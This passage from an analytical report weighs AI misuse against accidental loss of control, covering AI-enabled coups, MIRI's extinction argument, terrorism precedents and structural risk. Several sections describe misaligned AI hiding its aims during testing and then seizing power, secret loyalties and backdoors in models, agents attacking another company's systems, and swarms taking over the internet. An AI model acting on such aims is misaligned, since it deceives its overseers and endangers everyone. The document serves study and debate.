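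The majority's reasoning matters for the theory of AI-enabled coups. They accepted that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude so that it wouldn't perform authorised tasks. People worried about secret loyalties have reason to take that fear seriously, because a company able to disable an army's AI has power that no voter gave it. But Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. If open refusals are also grounds for exclusion, a government can choose suppliers whose models refuse less.

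### Does AI yet replace the people a coup needs?

The evidence so far differs greatly between office work and physical force.

| People a usurper needs | How far AI has replaced them |
|---|---|
| Analysts who choose whom to watch | Substantially in some offices, such as the Chinese religious affairs unit |
| Engineers who build surveillance tools | Partly: one consultant with Claude built Mali's platform |
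| Censors | Partly: chatbots decline forbidden topics, but people still write the rules and tests |
| Soldiers and police who hold streets and buildings | Very little: some drones can finish an attack alone |
| Civil servants, judges and bank staff who make a new regime work | Very little: they may use AI but can still refuse |

People in the last row of the table caused Kapp's difficulties, and soldiers caused those of the Soviet plotters. AI could not have replaced either group by late 2026. The jobs it has begun to replace matter more to a government already in power, which can use cheap surveillance to find opponents before they organise. Current evidence therefore supports a gradual tightening of control better than a sudden coup by machines.

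### What might stop it

Rival states could resist a regime that tried to extend its rule abroad, especially if they had comparable AI. They could do less about a takeover inside a nuclear-armed country, because intervening could start the great-power war that the Center on Long-Term Risk ranks so high. Competition between companies helps in a similar way. By May 2026 the Pentagon had reportedly agreed to use models from eight companies in classified systems, according to the Congressional Research Service. None of them was then the only possible source of military AI, but having several suppliers also lets a government replace one that refuses its requests.

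Courts can protect a company or citizen from retaliation, as Judge Lin did, but they rule only on the questions before them. The Cato Institute (2026) points out that she declined to rule on surveillance or autonomous weapons because these were not for her to decide in that case. In April the appeals court had already refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the court was reluctant to manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". A coup might well create its own emergency, which could make courts similarly reluctant to intervene, and it could be over before a court scheduled a hearing.

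Campaign groups want legislators to take on the job, arguing in a letter reported in Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026) that Americans should not have to rely on a private company as the last line of defence for their rights. Contracts offer some protection in the meantime. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its defence contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Such limits on military AI therefore remained after Anthropic's exclusion, but a contract binds only while somebody is willing and able to enforce it.

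Soldiers can stop a coup by disobeying orders, and AI models that refuse to help with one would be the closest substitute. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to adopt rules against using AI for coups, audit models for hidden loyalties and share access among several parties. The surveillance cases suggest that refusals slow only some customers. Refusals are also less effective against the developer, who can retrain the model, or a state that runs its own.

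### Why such a regime might last

A pandemic that killed 20 million people would leave more than 99 per cent of humanity alive and free to rebuild. A worldwide dictatorship could kill far fewer people and still do more lasting damage if nobody could ever remove it. Past dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, his inner circle split, soldiers refused to fire or a foreign army invaded. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks surveillance, mass persuasion and an automated economy that rewards centralisation could reinforce one another and make control more stable than before. If machines did most of the work, strikes would also be much less effective.

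AI might also make succession easier to manage. Anthropic found that someone working alongside one of the Iranian units had cloned the voices of three writers and prepared narratives for the Supreme Leader's succession. In a more extreme case, AI systems could keep enforcing a ruler's orders after the ruler's death.

The idea that an AI-backed dictatorship could be permanent is still a conjecture. Automated armies would need chips, power and repairs, and a system that obeys whoever holds the right credentials might be captured in a palace coup. The possibility still matters when weighing remedies, because Bostrom's proposed protection against small groups, close monitoring of every citizen, would also give a dictator much of what he needs.

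### What would settle the disagreement

The most useful measurement would be how much force a government can use without relying on people who could refuse. Armies could disclose which weapons select targets on their own, how many they have and who can countermand an order. The case for expecting a sudden coup would weaken if security forces still depended on large numbers of people after AI had become much more capable, and would become much stronger if a few commanders could direct whole units of machines.

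Researchers should run blind tests for secret loyalties, in which auditors examine many models without knowing which, if any, have them. Reliable detection would remove much of the worry about secret loyalties, provided that governments let independent auditors examine military systems too. Researchers could also test whether a model still refuses to help seize power after its own developer tries to train that refusal away, since such training is harder to resist than a customer's request.

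## The view that accidents are the greater danger

A ruler who replaces soldiers and officials with AI needs the AI to obey him. Some researchers doubt that AI systems far more capable than people will obey anyone. They expect the worst catastrophe to come from a system that no one can control, including anyone who meant to misuse it.

The best-known version of this view is in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and Nate Soares is its president. They argue that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. A superintelligence is an AI system that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including science, business and war. On their account, the result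 would be the same whether the builder was a terrorist or a well-meaning democracy.

### The argument in four premises

The case for ranking accidents above misuse runs as follows:

1. Misuse requires an AI system that does what its user wants.
2. Nobody knows how to secure this for systems far more capable than people.
3. Such systems would therefore bring about the worst outcomes whatever their users intended.
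4. That confines misuse to weaker systems, and humanity would survive the harm they can do.

Yudkowsky and Soares supply the second and third premises. The first underlies a reply by Rob Bensinger of MIRI to Krueger's 2023 post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. Krueger considers the distinction misleading. Bensinger answered that what someone wanted to do with an AI system doesn't matter if they are completely unable to do it. The fourth premise is the weakest, and Bensinger accepts it only in part.

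### How much control a misuser needs

Someone who uses AI to gain money or power needs a system that delivers it and leaves them able to enjoy it. MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay on why the institute expects human extinction, separates two difficulties in giving a system a goal. Developers must choose a goal that stays harmless when a very capable system pursues it, and they must get that goal into the system. MIRI considers the second task so far from solved that nobody could "make wishes" with a superintelligence, even foolish ones. This would apply to malicious users as much as to well-meaning ones.

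The premise fails for people who want everyone dead. They could release a system knowing that nobody can steer it, and this would be misuse because the harm is deliberate, even though they don't control the system. But if MIRI is right about the rest of its argument, these people add little to the danger, because careful developers would eventually cause the same result by mistake.

### Why steering might fail

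Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing its goals line by line, and many different internal goals can produce the same good behaviour. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants and gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. An AI system might likewise learn an aim that matches its developers' wishes during training but departs from them once it has more options.

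Tests before release may not reveal whether a system would seize power if it could. The system has no chance to do so during testing, and a capable one could behave well until the opportunity came. According to MIRI, watching how someone handles power in a board game would not show whether to trust them with real power. Developers would therefore have to succeed the first time a system had that opportunity, whereas they have improved today's models by failing repeatedly and correcting the faults.

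MIRI also quotes OpenAI, which wrote in July 2023 that it had no solution for steering or controlling a superintelligent AI. Ten months later, the company disbanded the team responsible for finding one. OpenAI's statement is good evidence that no method existed then, but much weaker evidence about what researchers could achieve with more time. The head of a rival company was still asking for more time to work on the problem in September 2026, and MIRI thinks researchers might need several generations. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists the difficulty of alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, as one of three questions the book leaves open.

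### Why the user's intention would drop out

The third premise depends on the claim that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged and controls more resources. The chess program Stockfish captures pieces because that helps it win, not because it hates its opponent. Similarly, a superintelligence with the wrong goal would have reason to disable people who might switch it off or build a rival. MIRI writes that such a system would control its developer, rather than the other way around.

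To explain why it thinks people would lose a contest with AI, MIRI compares the AI to a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times faster than normal. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to find ways to need fewer. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not respond aggressively.

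Lawfare's second open question is whether a misaligned system would defeat humanity, and no experiment can answer it safely. A system could also try to and fail, but still do enormous damage. The third premise doesn't cover such cases, although they may happen first.

### A swarm that nobody sent

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems during a test, Amodei (2026) asked in *We Must Pace the Frontier* what would happen if a similar group were more capable but just as misaligned. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a single controller. The damage might run to hundreds of billions of dollars, and he expects the possible scale to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without adequate guardrails.

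A loss of that size would exceed the threshold of 100 billion dollars but would be far less severe than the death of a tenth of humanity. The scenario therefore supports the claim that an accident could soon be catastrophic, but not the claim about extinction. It also assumes that misalignment will not diminish as capabilities grow and that network defenders will not catch up. Amodei's other reason for alarm is that AI has been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer of 2026, which would give both developers and defenders less time. His forecast of six to twelve months covers March to September 2027, so it has not yet been tested.

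Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive, Amodei, wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Amodei's stake in the outcome is a good reason to have outsiders check his forecast, though it does not show where the forecast goes wrong.

Amodei still thinks AI could let small groups kill on a mass scale. The September essay lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the serious risks, along with loss of control. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, treats the two dangers alike, in that misuse depends on the safeguards developers build and test, and loss of control depends on how carefully they train and inspect their models. MIRI would agree about misuse but deny that any developer yet knows enough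 to keep control of a model through careful training and inspection.

### Could humanity survive everything obedient AI can do?

People can already direct today's AI systems to do a great deal of work, some of it harmful. Suppose the fears behind Anthropic's precautions with Claude Opus 4 prove correct and a model like it contributes to a pandemic. A disease that killed a billion people would be the deadliest event in history, but about seven billion people would still be alive. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for pandemics if it concerns only human survival. Recovery is less certain, because a society that had lost so many people might also lose the institutions it needed to manage later dangers, including misaligned AI.

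Dictatorship is a harder case for this view, because a permanent one could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed few people. Today's models already help governments with surveillance but cannot replace their soldiers, so they do not yet make a regime permanent.

The premise is weakest for the period between today's models and superintelligence. Systems might then be able to staff an army and a secret police while still obeying orders, and this is when the coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe would happen. MIRI expects the period to be short because AI systems that do AI research would soon produce much stronger ones. If so, a usurper would have little time to use an obedient system before somebody built a disobedient one. Slowing development would give alignment researchers more time but would also lengthen the period in which powerful systems still follow orders.

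Bensinger's position is more qualified than the fourth premise. In his replies to Krueger, he calls the risk of global totalitarianism small but non-negligible if researchers solve alignment. He sees a larger risk that developers who stop short of totalitarianism but lack moral humility will damage humanity's long-term potential by acting on their own idea of the good. In both cases, the AI would work as its owners intend, and humanity might not recover from the harm.

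### The dictator who loses control

Misuse of an AI system could lead to an accidental takeover by the system itself. Suppose a president orders an AI system to arrest his rivals and cancel an election. Once the system controls the police and the power grid, it no longer obeys him or anyone else.

Bensinger would count the case as an accident because events would unfold much as they would after any other loss of control. He is right about how it ends, but the case differs from other losses of control in how it could be prevented. Stopping the president from acquiring the system would have averted both the coup and the takeover. If the system had been better aligned, there would have been no takeover, but the coup would have succeeded. A worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, which MIRI wants, would prevent the takeover whether it counts as misuse or an accident, although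 the president could still attempt a coup with a weaker system.

The motives of people who would misuse AI also affect the risk of an accident. A ruler who fears losing office next month may switch on a system that a cautious developer would have tested for another year. Measures against such people can therefore also prevent some accidents.

### Does attention to misuse draw effort away?

People who consider accidents the greater danger complain that the public takes every warning about AI to be about deliberate harm. Steven Byrnes, commenting on Krueger's post, wrote that people keep assuming he means deliberate killing even after he has denied it 25 times. Krueger wants discussion of AI risk to focus on extinction because lesser abuses easily become political and make coordination harder.

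Misplaced attention to misuse would do more harm if it led governments to the wrong policy than if it only took up researchers' time. Someone who fears misuse will naturally want responsible people to build the technology first. Amodei argues that stopping or pausing AI development would be undesirable partly because authoritarian states must not get there before democracies do. MIRI replies that the "right" people do not need to build superintelligence before the "wrong" ones, because neither could control it. If MIRI is correct, fear of misuse encourages a race that makes a fatal accident likely.

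In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but he doubts that competent operations and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. He also objects that Anthropic's effort to lead on safety draws other companies into a faster race.

Fear of misuse can also be a reason to delay building powerful AI. One speaker in the dialogue *ASI will likely be misaligned* finds it a compelling reason to wait until countries coordinate better. MIRI's main proposal is for governments to create an "off switch" for advanced AI by tracking the necessary hardware, confining the work to monitored sites and preparing a chain of command for a shutdown. The same arrangements could halt a flood of false information from bots during a health emergency, whether or not somebody had released the bots on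 purpose. MIRI hopes that such uses will win over people who would not yet support a ban.

Some technical work also helps against both misuse and misalignment. Richard Ngo's talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* compares the risk that one AI system sends another a message that leads it to do something harmful with the risk that a human user "jailbreaks" a model by finding a message that gets round its refusals. A defence against one may help against the other. Amodei wants five elements in legislation. Three of them, risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside the companies, could cover both misuse and misalignment. The other two, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves and a slower pace for the whole field, mainly address loss of control.

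The two concerns still compete for the time gained. Amodei wants to use an extra year or two to advance alignment, and Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists his priorities as operational excellence, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing. On this point Amodei, the most prominent defender of the view about small groups, is close to those who rank accidents first. Companies could show how far work on one problem displaces work on the other by publishing how many researchers they assign to each.

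Other measures conflict with each other. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) observes that some dangers call for tighter control over AI and others for wider distribution, so a remedy for one scenario may worsen another. MIRI's monitored sites would make it harder for a reckless company to build a superintelligence in secret. But they would also put the most capable systems in a few places under government supervision, the arrangement a would-be dictator would prefer.

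### The reply from those who rank misuse first

People who put misuse first can accept everything MIRI believes about superintelligence and still worry about what happens before uncontrollable superintelligence exists, because obedient AI systems already do. What happens in that period is the third question that, according to Lawfare, the book leaves open. A war or an engineered pandemic could scatter the researchers and break the international agreements that a solution to misalignment depends on.

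Their best argument, however, is about what would happen if alignment research succeeded. In an interview with Clearer Thinking, MIRI's Malo Bourgon said that anyone who really had a superintelligence would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the world. Successful alignment would therefore probably give that advantage to whichever government or company controlled the system. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, raises the possibility that a superintelligence could discover simple recipes for mass harm, much like the easy bomb in Bostrom's thought experiment. A system that only answered questions honestly could then be enough for a catastrophe, even if its owner meant no harm.

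The weight this reply deserves depends on the chance of losing control. Assume for illustration that somebody builds a superintelligence, that losing control of it always causes an existential catastrophe, and that keeping control leaves a 20 per cent chance of such a catastrophe through misuse. The last column adds the two risks.

| Chance of losing control | Risk from accidents | Risk from misuse | Total |
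|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 2% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 60% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 28% |

Misuse becomes the greater danger once the chance of losing control falls below about 17 per cent, or a somewhat higher figure if one also counts the misuse of earlier, weaker systems. Two people who agree about how rulers and terrorists behave can therefore disagree about which danger is greater, because they disagree about how hard it is technically to keep AI under control. On these numbers, alignment research that cut the chance of losing control from 90 to 10 per cent would reduce the total risk by more than two-thirds, even though the risk from misuse would grow ninefold.

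## The view that misuse is a familiar problem that ordinary defences can contain

The calculation above assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say policy should instead start by treating AI as a general-purpose technology, like the internet. They argue that society can contain its misuse mainly by strengthening existing protections.

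"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment the most speculative danger it discusses, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. It argues that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, job losses and the decline of democracy matter more than any single disaster, including one caused by misuse. The paper leaves out military AI, so it does not address the wars that the Center on Long-Term Risk ranks so high.

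### Why a model cannot judge every request

A phishing email might tell an office worker that a deadline is close and ask them to click a link. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which the model writing the email has no access to. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a model would have to refuse to write any emails to reliably refuse to write phishing emails.

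Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem in biology, where most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary bioengineering. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user does with them. They originally listed intimate images made without consent too, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person shown had consented.

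A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* accepts many of these points but argues that some protections belong inside the model, depending on the case. Some users reveal their purpose, as the operation that asked Claude for help with covert interrogation did. Agents also weaken the original argument, because a chatbot may be shown only one email, while an agent running a whole fraud also has the list of victims and the stolen passwords. A careful attacker could still split the work between several accounts, so the original argument applies better to skilled attackers than to careless ones.

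### Where the defences would go

Narayanan and Kapoor want most protection placed "downstream", at the points where an attacker has to act on the world. Email filters catch suspicious messages, browsers block malicious sites, and sellers of synthetic DNA can screen their orders. These measures work equally well whether the attacker learned from a chatbot, a book or a colleague. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore say that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk "than it is an internet risk".

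Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and defenders responded with faster software patches, safer browsers and rewards for people who reported flaws. Automated tools that search for flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years and are free to download. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these tools helped defenders more than attackers, because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. They oppose most limits on who may have powerful models, because these would take tools away from defenders, while determined attackers would train their own.

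*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a follow-up essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is less reassuring about the transition. It recalls that 15-year-olds once brought down leading shopping sites and search engines, and accepts that AI might again upset the balance between attackers and defenders, which would put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk. It also admits that American governments have done little to build resilience, which it defines as the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Many of the ordinary defences this view relies on therefore do not yet exist where people need them.

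People who hold this view prefer strengthening defences to restricting access to models, partly because they estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best ones. If restricting access delays wide availability by only a few months, a country gains little unless it uses that time to improve its defences.

### Measuring what AI adds

Narayanan and Kapoor want researchers to measure marginal risk, the harm AI adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall after release. Unlike uplift, marginal risk also accounts for the defences an attacker would meet.

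The invented numbers below show why the defences matter.

| Case | Phishing emails sent | Share that filters stop | Emails that arrive | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 million | 99% | 10,000 | – |
| AI doubles the volume | 2 million | 99% | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Filters improve in response | 2 million | 99.5% | 10,000 | 0 |
| AI emails are harder to detect | 2 million | 98% | 40,000 | 30,000 |

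In the last three rows, criminals get the same help with volume, but the marginal risk ranges from zero to three times the original problem.

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing a type of misuse: identifying the threat and the likely attackers, describing the existing danger, describing the existing defences, showing what the model adds to the danger, estimating how easily defenders could adapt, and stating the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. Those six had not demonstrated an increase in risk, although this does not show that they were wrong.

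When they applied the steps themselves, they judged the marginal risk from faked intimate images considerable, because open-weight models let people without editing skills produce images of a specific person on a phone or laptop. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws low, because good tools were already available and there was no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open-weight models. The low rating dates from February 2024 and is not a reliable guide to current AI, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

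Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a growing danger. If each of ten successive models raises the risk by 10 per cent, every increase looks modest, but the risk grows to about 2.6 times its original level. A fixed baseline, such as a search engine without AI, avoids this problem. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge a deeper limitation of their method, which cannot assess dangers nobody has thought of.

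### What terrorists have done with technology

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026), terrorism specialists Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian report that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. A failed experiment with a new weapon wastes money, embarrasses the group and can lead the police to its members. Most groups also have supporters whom they do not want to kill, which makes a contagious disease a poor weapon for them.

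Terrorists adopt new technology once it is cheap and common. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (2026), describe how Islamic State improved its vehicle bombs through trial and error in the mid-2010s. The bombs got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the group's engineers had died. The decline suggests that much of the group's skill was tacit knowledge, which a manual could not replace. The dispute is over whether an AI adviser could replace more of it than a manual can.

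The group has so far used AI with enthusiasm but little understanding. In June 2025 a magazine published by its Afghan branch called using AI a personal religious duty, then retracted the claim. The magazine also recommended using AI to plan a modest-fashion business, among other things. Supporters have asked chatbots about explosives and cyberattacks, but Broekaert and Clarke could not establish whether the supporters got anything useful. They found little evidence that AI-made propaganda had increased the group's audience or recruitment.

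Byman and Subrahmanian expect the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Broekaert and Clarke think AI only moderately increases the severity of the more likely scenarios, though it makes the worst cases worse. They warn that small gains in efficiency can add up. They also say that when terrorists adopt a technology, their first attempts are typically clumsy, but they improve, and effective use then rises sharply. So terrorists' use of AI, which is amateurish today, could become more effective.

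### What Aum Shinrikyo could and could not do

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader prophesied the end of the world, had advantages few violent groups have had. In the early 1990s it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and most estimates put its wealth at several hundred million dollars or more. It recruited science graduates, built its own laboratories and spent years trying to make biological and chemical weapons.

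The biological programme failed. The cult tried several times to spread disease in and around Tokyo but caused no known deaths, and one attempt used a harmless strain of bacteria. Its chemists did produce nerve gas, which killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994. In March 1995 members released more of it on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. A fourteenth victim died in 2020.

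People who think ordinary defences can cope point out that Aum Shinrikyo killed few people for the money it spent. A month after the cult's 1995 attack in Tokyo, an American with one main accomplice and far less money killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a conventional bomb. They argue that if the cult's scientists could not start an epidemic with years of funding, one person with a chatbot should find it even harder.

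People who fear small groups draw the opposite lesson. The cult had the motive and the money but failed because it lacked technical competence. An AI adviser that noticed the cult had the wrong strain would be providing the kind of technical support Amodei worries about. Although almost nine months had passed since the Matsumoto attack, the police did not prevent the one in Tokyo, and a smaller group would have been harder to notice.

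The case is good evidence that money, degrees and published knowledge are not enough. It is much weaker evidence about what AI would change, because the cult's problems were partly technical and partly the result of poor decisions. It prepared the Tokyo attack in a hurry because it expected a police raid. A capable model might correct a laboratory error but could do less to prevent a leader from making rash decisions.

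### Guns, bombs and better advice

If terrorists prefer familiar weapons, AI may do most of its harm by helping them use those weapons well. In *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, September 2026), Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, argues that this danger is more likely than an engineered plague. He writes that AI companies have hired specialists in weapons of mass destruction but done relatively little about conventional attacks.

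Brobst compares attacks of similar kinds with very different death tolls. The Boston Marathon bombers killed five people, while the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168. The San Bernardino attackers killed 14, while the Islamic State attacks on Paris killed 130. He attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI could improve. The comparison probably overstates how much advice from AI could help, because the Oklahoma City bomber had military training and the Paris attackers had the support of an organisation.

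Attackers have already consulted AI. American police described the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known incident in which someone used ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. Only the attacker died. According to CSIS, Indian investigators allege that the main suspect in a bombing in Delhi that November used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making a rocket. Neither case shows that the attack would have failed without AI.

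Even a large increase in such attacks would fall short of the higher thresholds for a catastrophe. Killing a million people would take nearly 6,000 bombings as deadly as the one in Oklahoma City, although a single one would exceed the 50-casualty threshold in some frontier AI laws. Brobst's argument is therefore a strong reason to protect the public from conventional attacks, but only a weak reason to rank them above pandemics as a danger to civilisation.

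His remedy also conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's. He wants models to be more careful about translating weapons manuals, but a model often cannot distinguish a militant from a historian or a soldier. He also wants companies to work with the police to identify suspicious accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor consider monitoring accounts easier than judging single requests, because an account's history may contain hundreds of requests. Monitoring helps only if somebody acts on the warnings. Broekaert and Clarke write that OpenAI failed to respond properly to flagged chats from the attacker in the 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

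### How far the record can be trusted

Almost all of this history predates models that can guide a person through difficult work. *AI is not normal technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from the gradual arrival of AI's effects to the conclusion that AI resembles earlier technologies. Effects may be gradual only at first. Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer on misuse. They accept that an attacker can skip the slow reorganisation a company needs before it benefits from AI, and they base their case on the balance between offence and defence instead of on slow adoption. The answer is only partial because each new model can also change that balance.

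The absence of disasters is also weak evidence. No terrorist has killed large numbers of people with a biological weapon in the 25 years since contaminated letters killed five people in the United States in 2001. But a rare event can easily not happen for that long, and governments keep many failed plots secret. Broekaert and Clarke think few plots involving AI are known because outsiders can see so little.

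Defences that worked against a few skilled attackers may also fail against many. Controls on materials that stop 99 of every 100 attempts to make a biological weapon may be enough while attempts are very rare, but not if AI makes them common. The same failure rate would be tolerable in an email filter, but a single success with a contagious disease could kill millions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use AI too, for example to improve the screening of DNA orders. This reply is most convincing for software, where one repair can protect millions of computers, and less so for controls on materials, which need every supplier to cooperate.

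Byman and Subrahmanian also warn that cults and individuals who hate society as a whole lack the reasons ordinary terrorist groups have to avoid causing a pandemic. A record drawn mostly from political groups is therefore a poor guide to how such people would behave.

### Findings that would count against this view

Kapoor and colleagues say their reassuring judgement about software flaws depends on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and investing in using them, and on the offence-defence balance not shifting dramatically as models improve. If attackers regularly broke into well-maintained systems faster than the owners could repair them, the main precedent for this view would no longer hold.

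For terrorism, the most useful figure would be the share of plots that fail because the attackers are incompetent. If AI mostly saves attackers time, that share should stay about the same. If it fell steeply among people with no training or organisation behind them, that would suggest AI was supplying the skill they lacked. Laboratory trials with beginners can test for the same effect in biology before anyone attempts an attack.

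The view could also fail for political reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that screening, patches and well-funded public agencies would contain misuse, but hospitals and power grids would still be exposed if governments had not paid for those defences before freely available models gained dangerous abilities.

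## The view that the line between misuse and accident misleads

Some researchers object to dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents at all. They argue that the division leaves out competitive pressure, lets reckless developers avoid blame, and separates dangers that need the same defences. For example, if a hacker uses AI to shut down a hospital whose government never funded its cyber defences, the hacker is guilty, but calling the attack "misuse" draws attention away from the lack of funding, which also helped cause the harm.

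### Causes further back

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that the labels "misuse" and "accident" tend to concern only the last step before the harm, when a person misuses a technology or a system malfunctions. Policymakers who think this way write ethical guidelines, restrict obviously dangerous technology and punish culprits, but pay less attention to what made the last step likely.

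One of their examples is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned that brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Better vision software would not have removed those pressures.

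Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether changing one person's behaviour would have greatly reduced the danger. If the danger would have stayed about the same, its cause is structural. They compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. The Uber crash was not purely structural, because one manager could have prevented it by insisting on keeping the brake.

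An arms race could lead to a catastrophe that is neither misuse nor accident. Suppose AI lets a country track its rival's missiles and submarines. The rival may fear losing its ability to retaliate, and so feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. War could then break out even if every AI system worked as intended and nobody wanted a war, and the fighting itself might involve no AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this is. But if it is plausible, neither identity checks nor more reliable software would remove the pressure to strike first. Zwetsloot and Dafoe look instead to collective agreements such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which lasted from 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002.

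### Recklessness

Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, thinks most existential risk from AI is structural, like the risk from climate change. He objects to the word "accident" mainly because he thinks it lets developers escape responsibility. Suppose the head of a company believes its next model has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but releases it anyway because the profits would be enormous. Krueger would not call the resulting catastrophe an accident, because in his view "a known side-effect is not an accident". He would not call it misuse either, since he thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

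Several people who replied to Krueger thought he had misread the word "accident". Steven Byrnes pointed out that President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had the word in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said that people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that blaming developers makes people think more careful developers would be enough.

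Byrnes and Shah are right that people can be to blame for accidents. But Krueger has found a gap in the distinction between accident and misuse, which is based on what people wanted and leaves out what they foresaw. Seb Farquhar placed negligence between the two. Another reader proposed calling the danger "recklessness", but Bensinger objected that researchers who do not feel reckless at work would think the warning did not apply to them.

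Someone may also knowingly accept a harm because it is far in the future. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, imagines Bob, who can buy an AI system that will make his struggling business thrive. He suspects that such systems will control everything within several hundred years, but he buys one anyway. If the systems eventually devote the universe's resources to keeping 21st-century businesses going, the outcome would, in Grace's view, involve misuse by Bob, misalignment in the systems' values and perhaps an accident by the legislators who left the decision to him. She concludes that the outcome needed both Bob and the misaligned system. That is a good reason not to choose a single label, but the labels also identify different places to intervene.

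### After the first instruction

In his 2024 talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo suggests dropping the distinction. People now use AI mainly as a tool, but as systems become more autonomous, misuse will consist of telling an agent to do something by itself. Ngo says the agent's behavior will then look identical in many ways to that of a misaligned agent that chose the same aim, "except for the very first bit". *AI-enabled coups* similarly compares a superhuman AI system that seizes power for itself with one that seizes power for the small group that controls it.

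Ngo finds the same overlap in technical work. A misaligned model might behave well for months and then switch to a different plan, and a model with a "backdoor", a hidden trigger that somebody planted, might also change suddenly. In both cases, researchers have to find the rare inputs that cause the change.

Ngo also thinks the labels "misuse" and "accident" group together problems that need different policies. For example, terrorists and states could both misuse AI to build biological weapons. People usually discuss the danger from terrorists, which is a reason to restrict open-weight models. But Ngo thinks military programmes probably build most of the worst biological weapons. States will have capable AI with or without open-weight models, so making models freely available might help defenders more than attackers.

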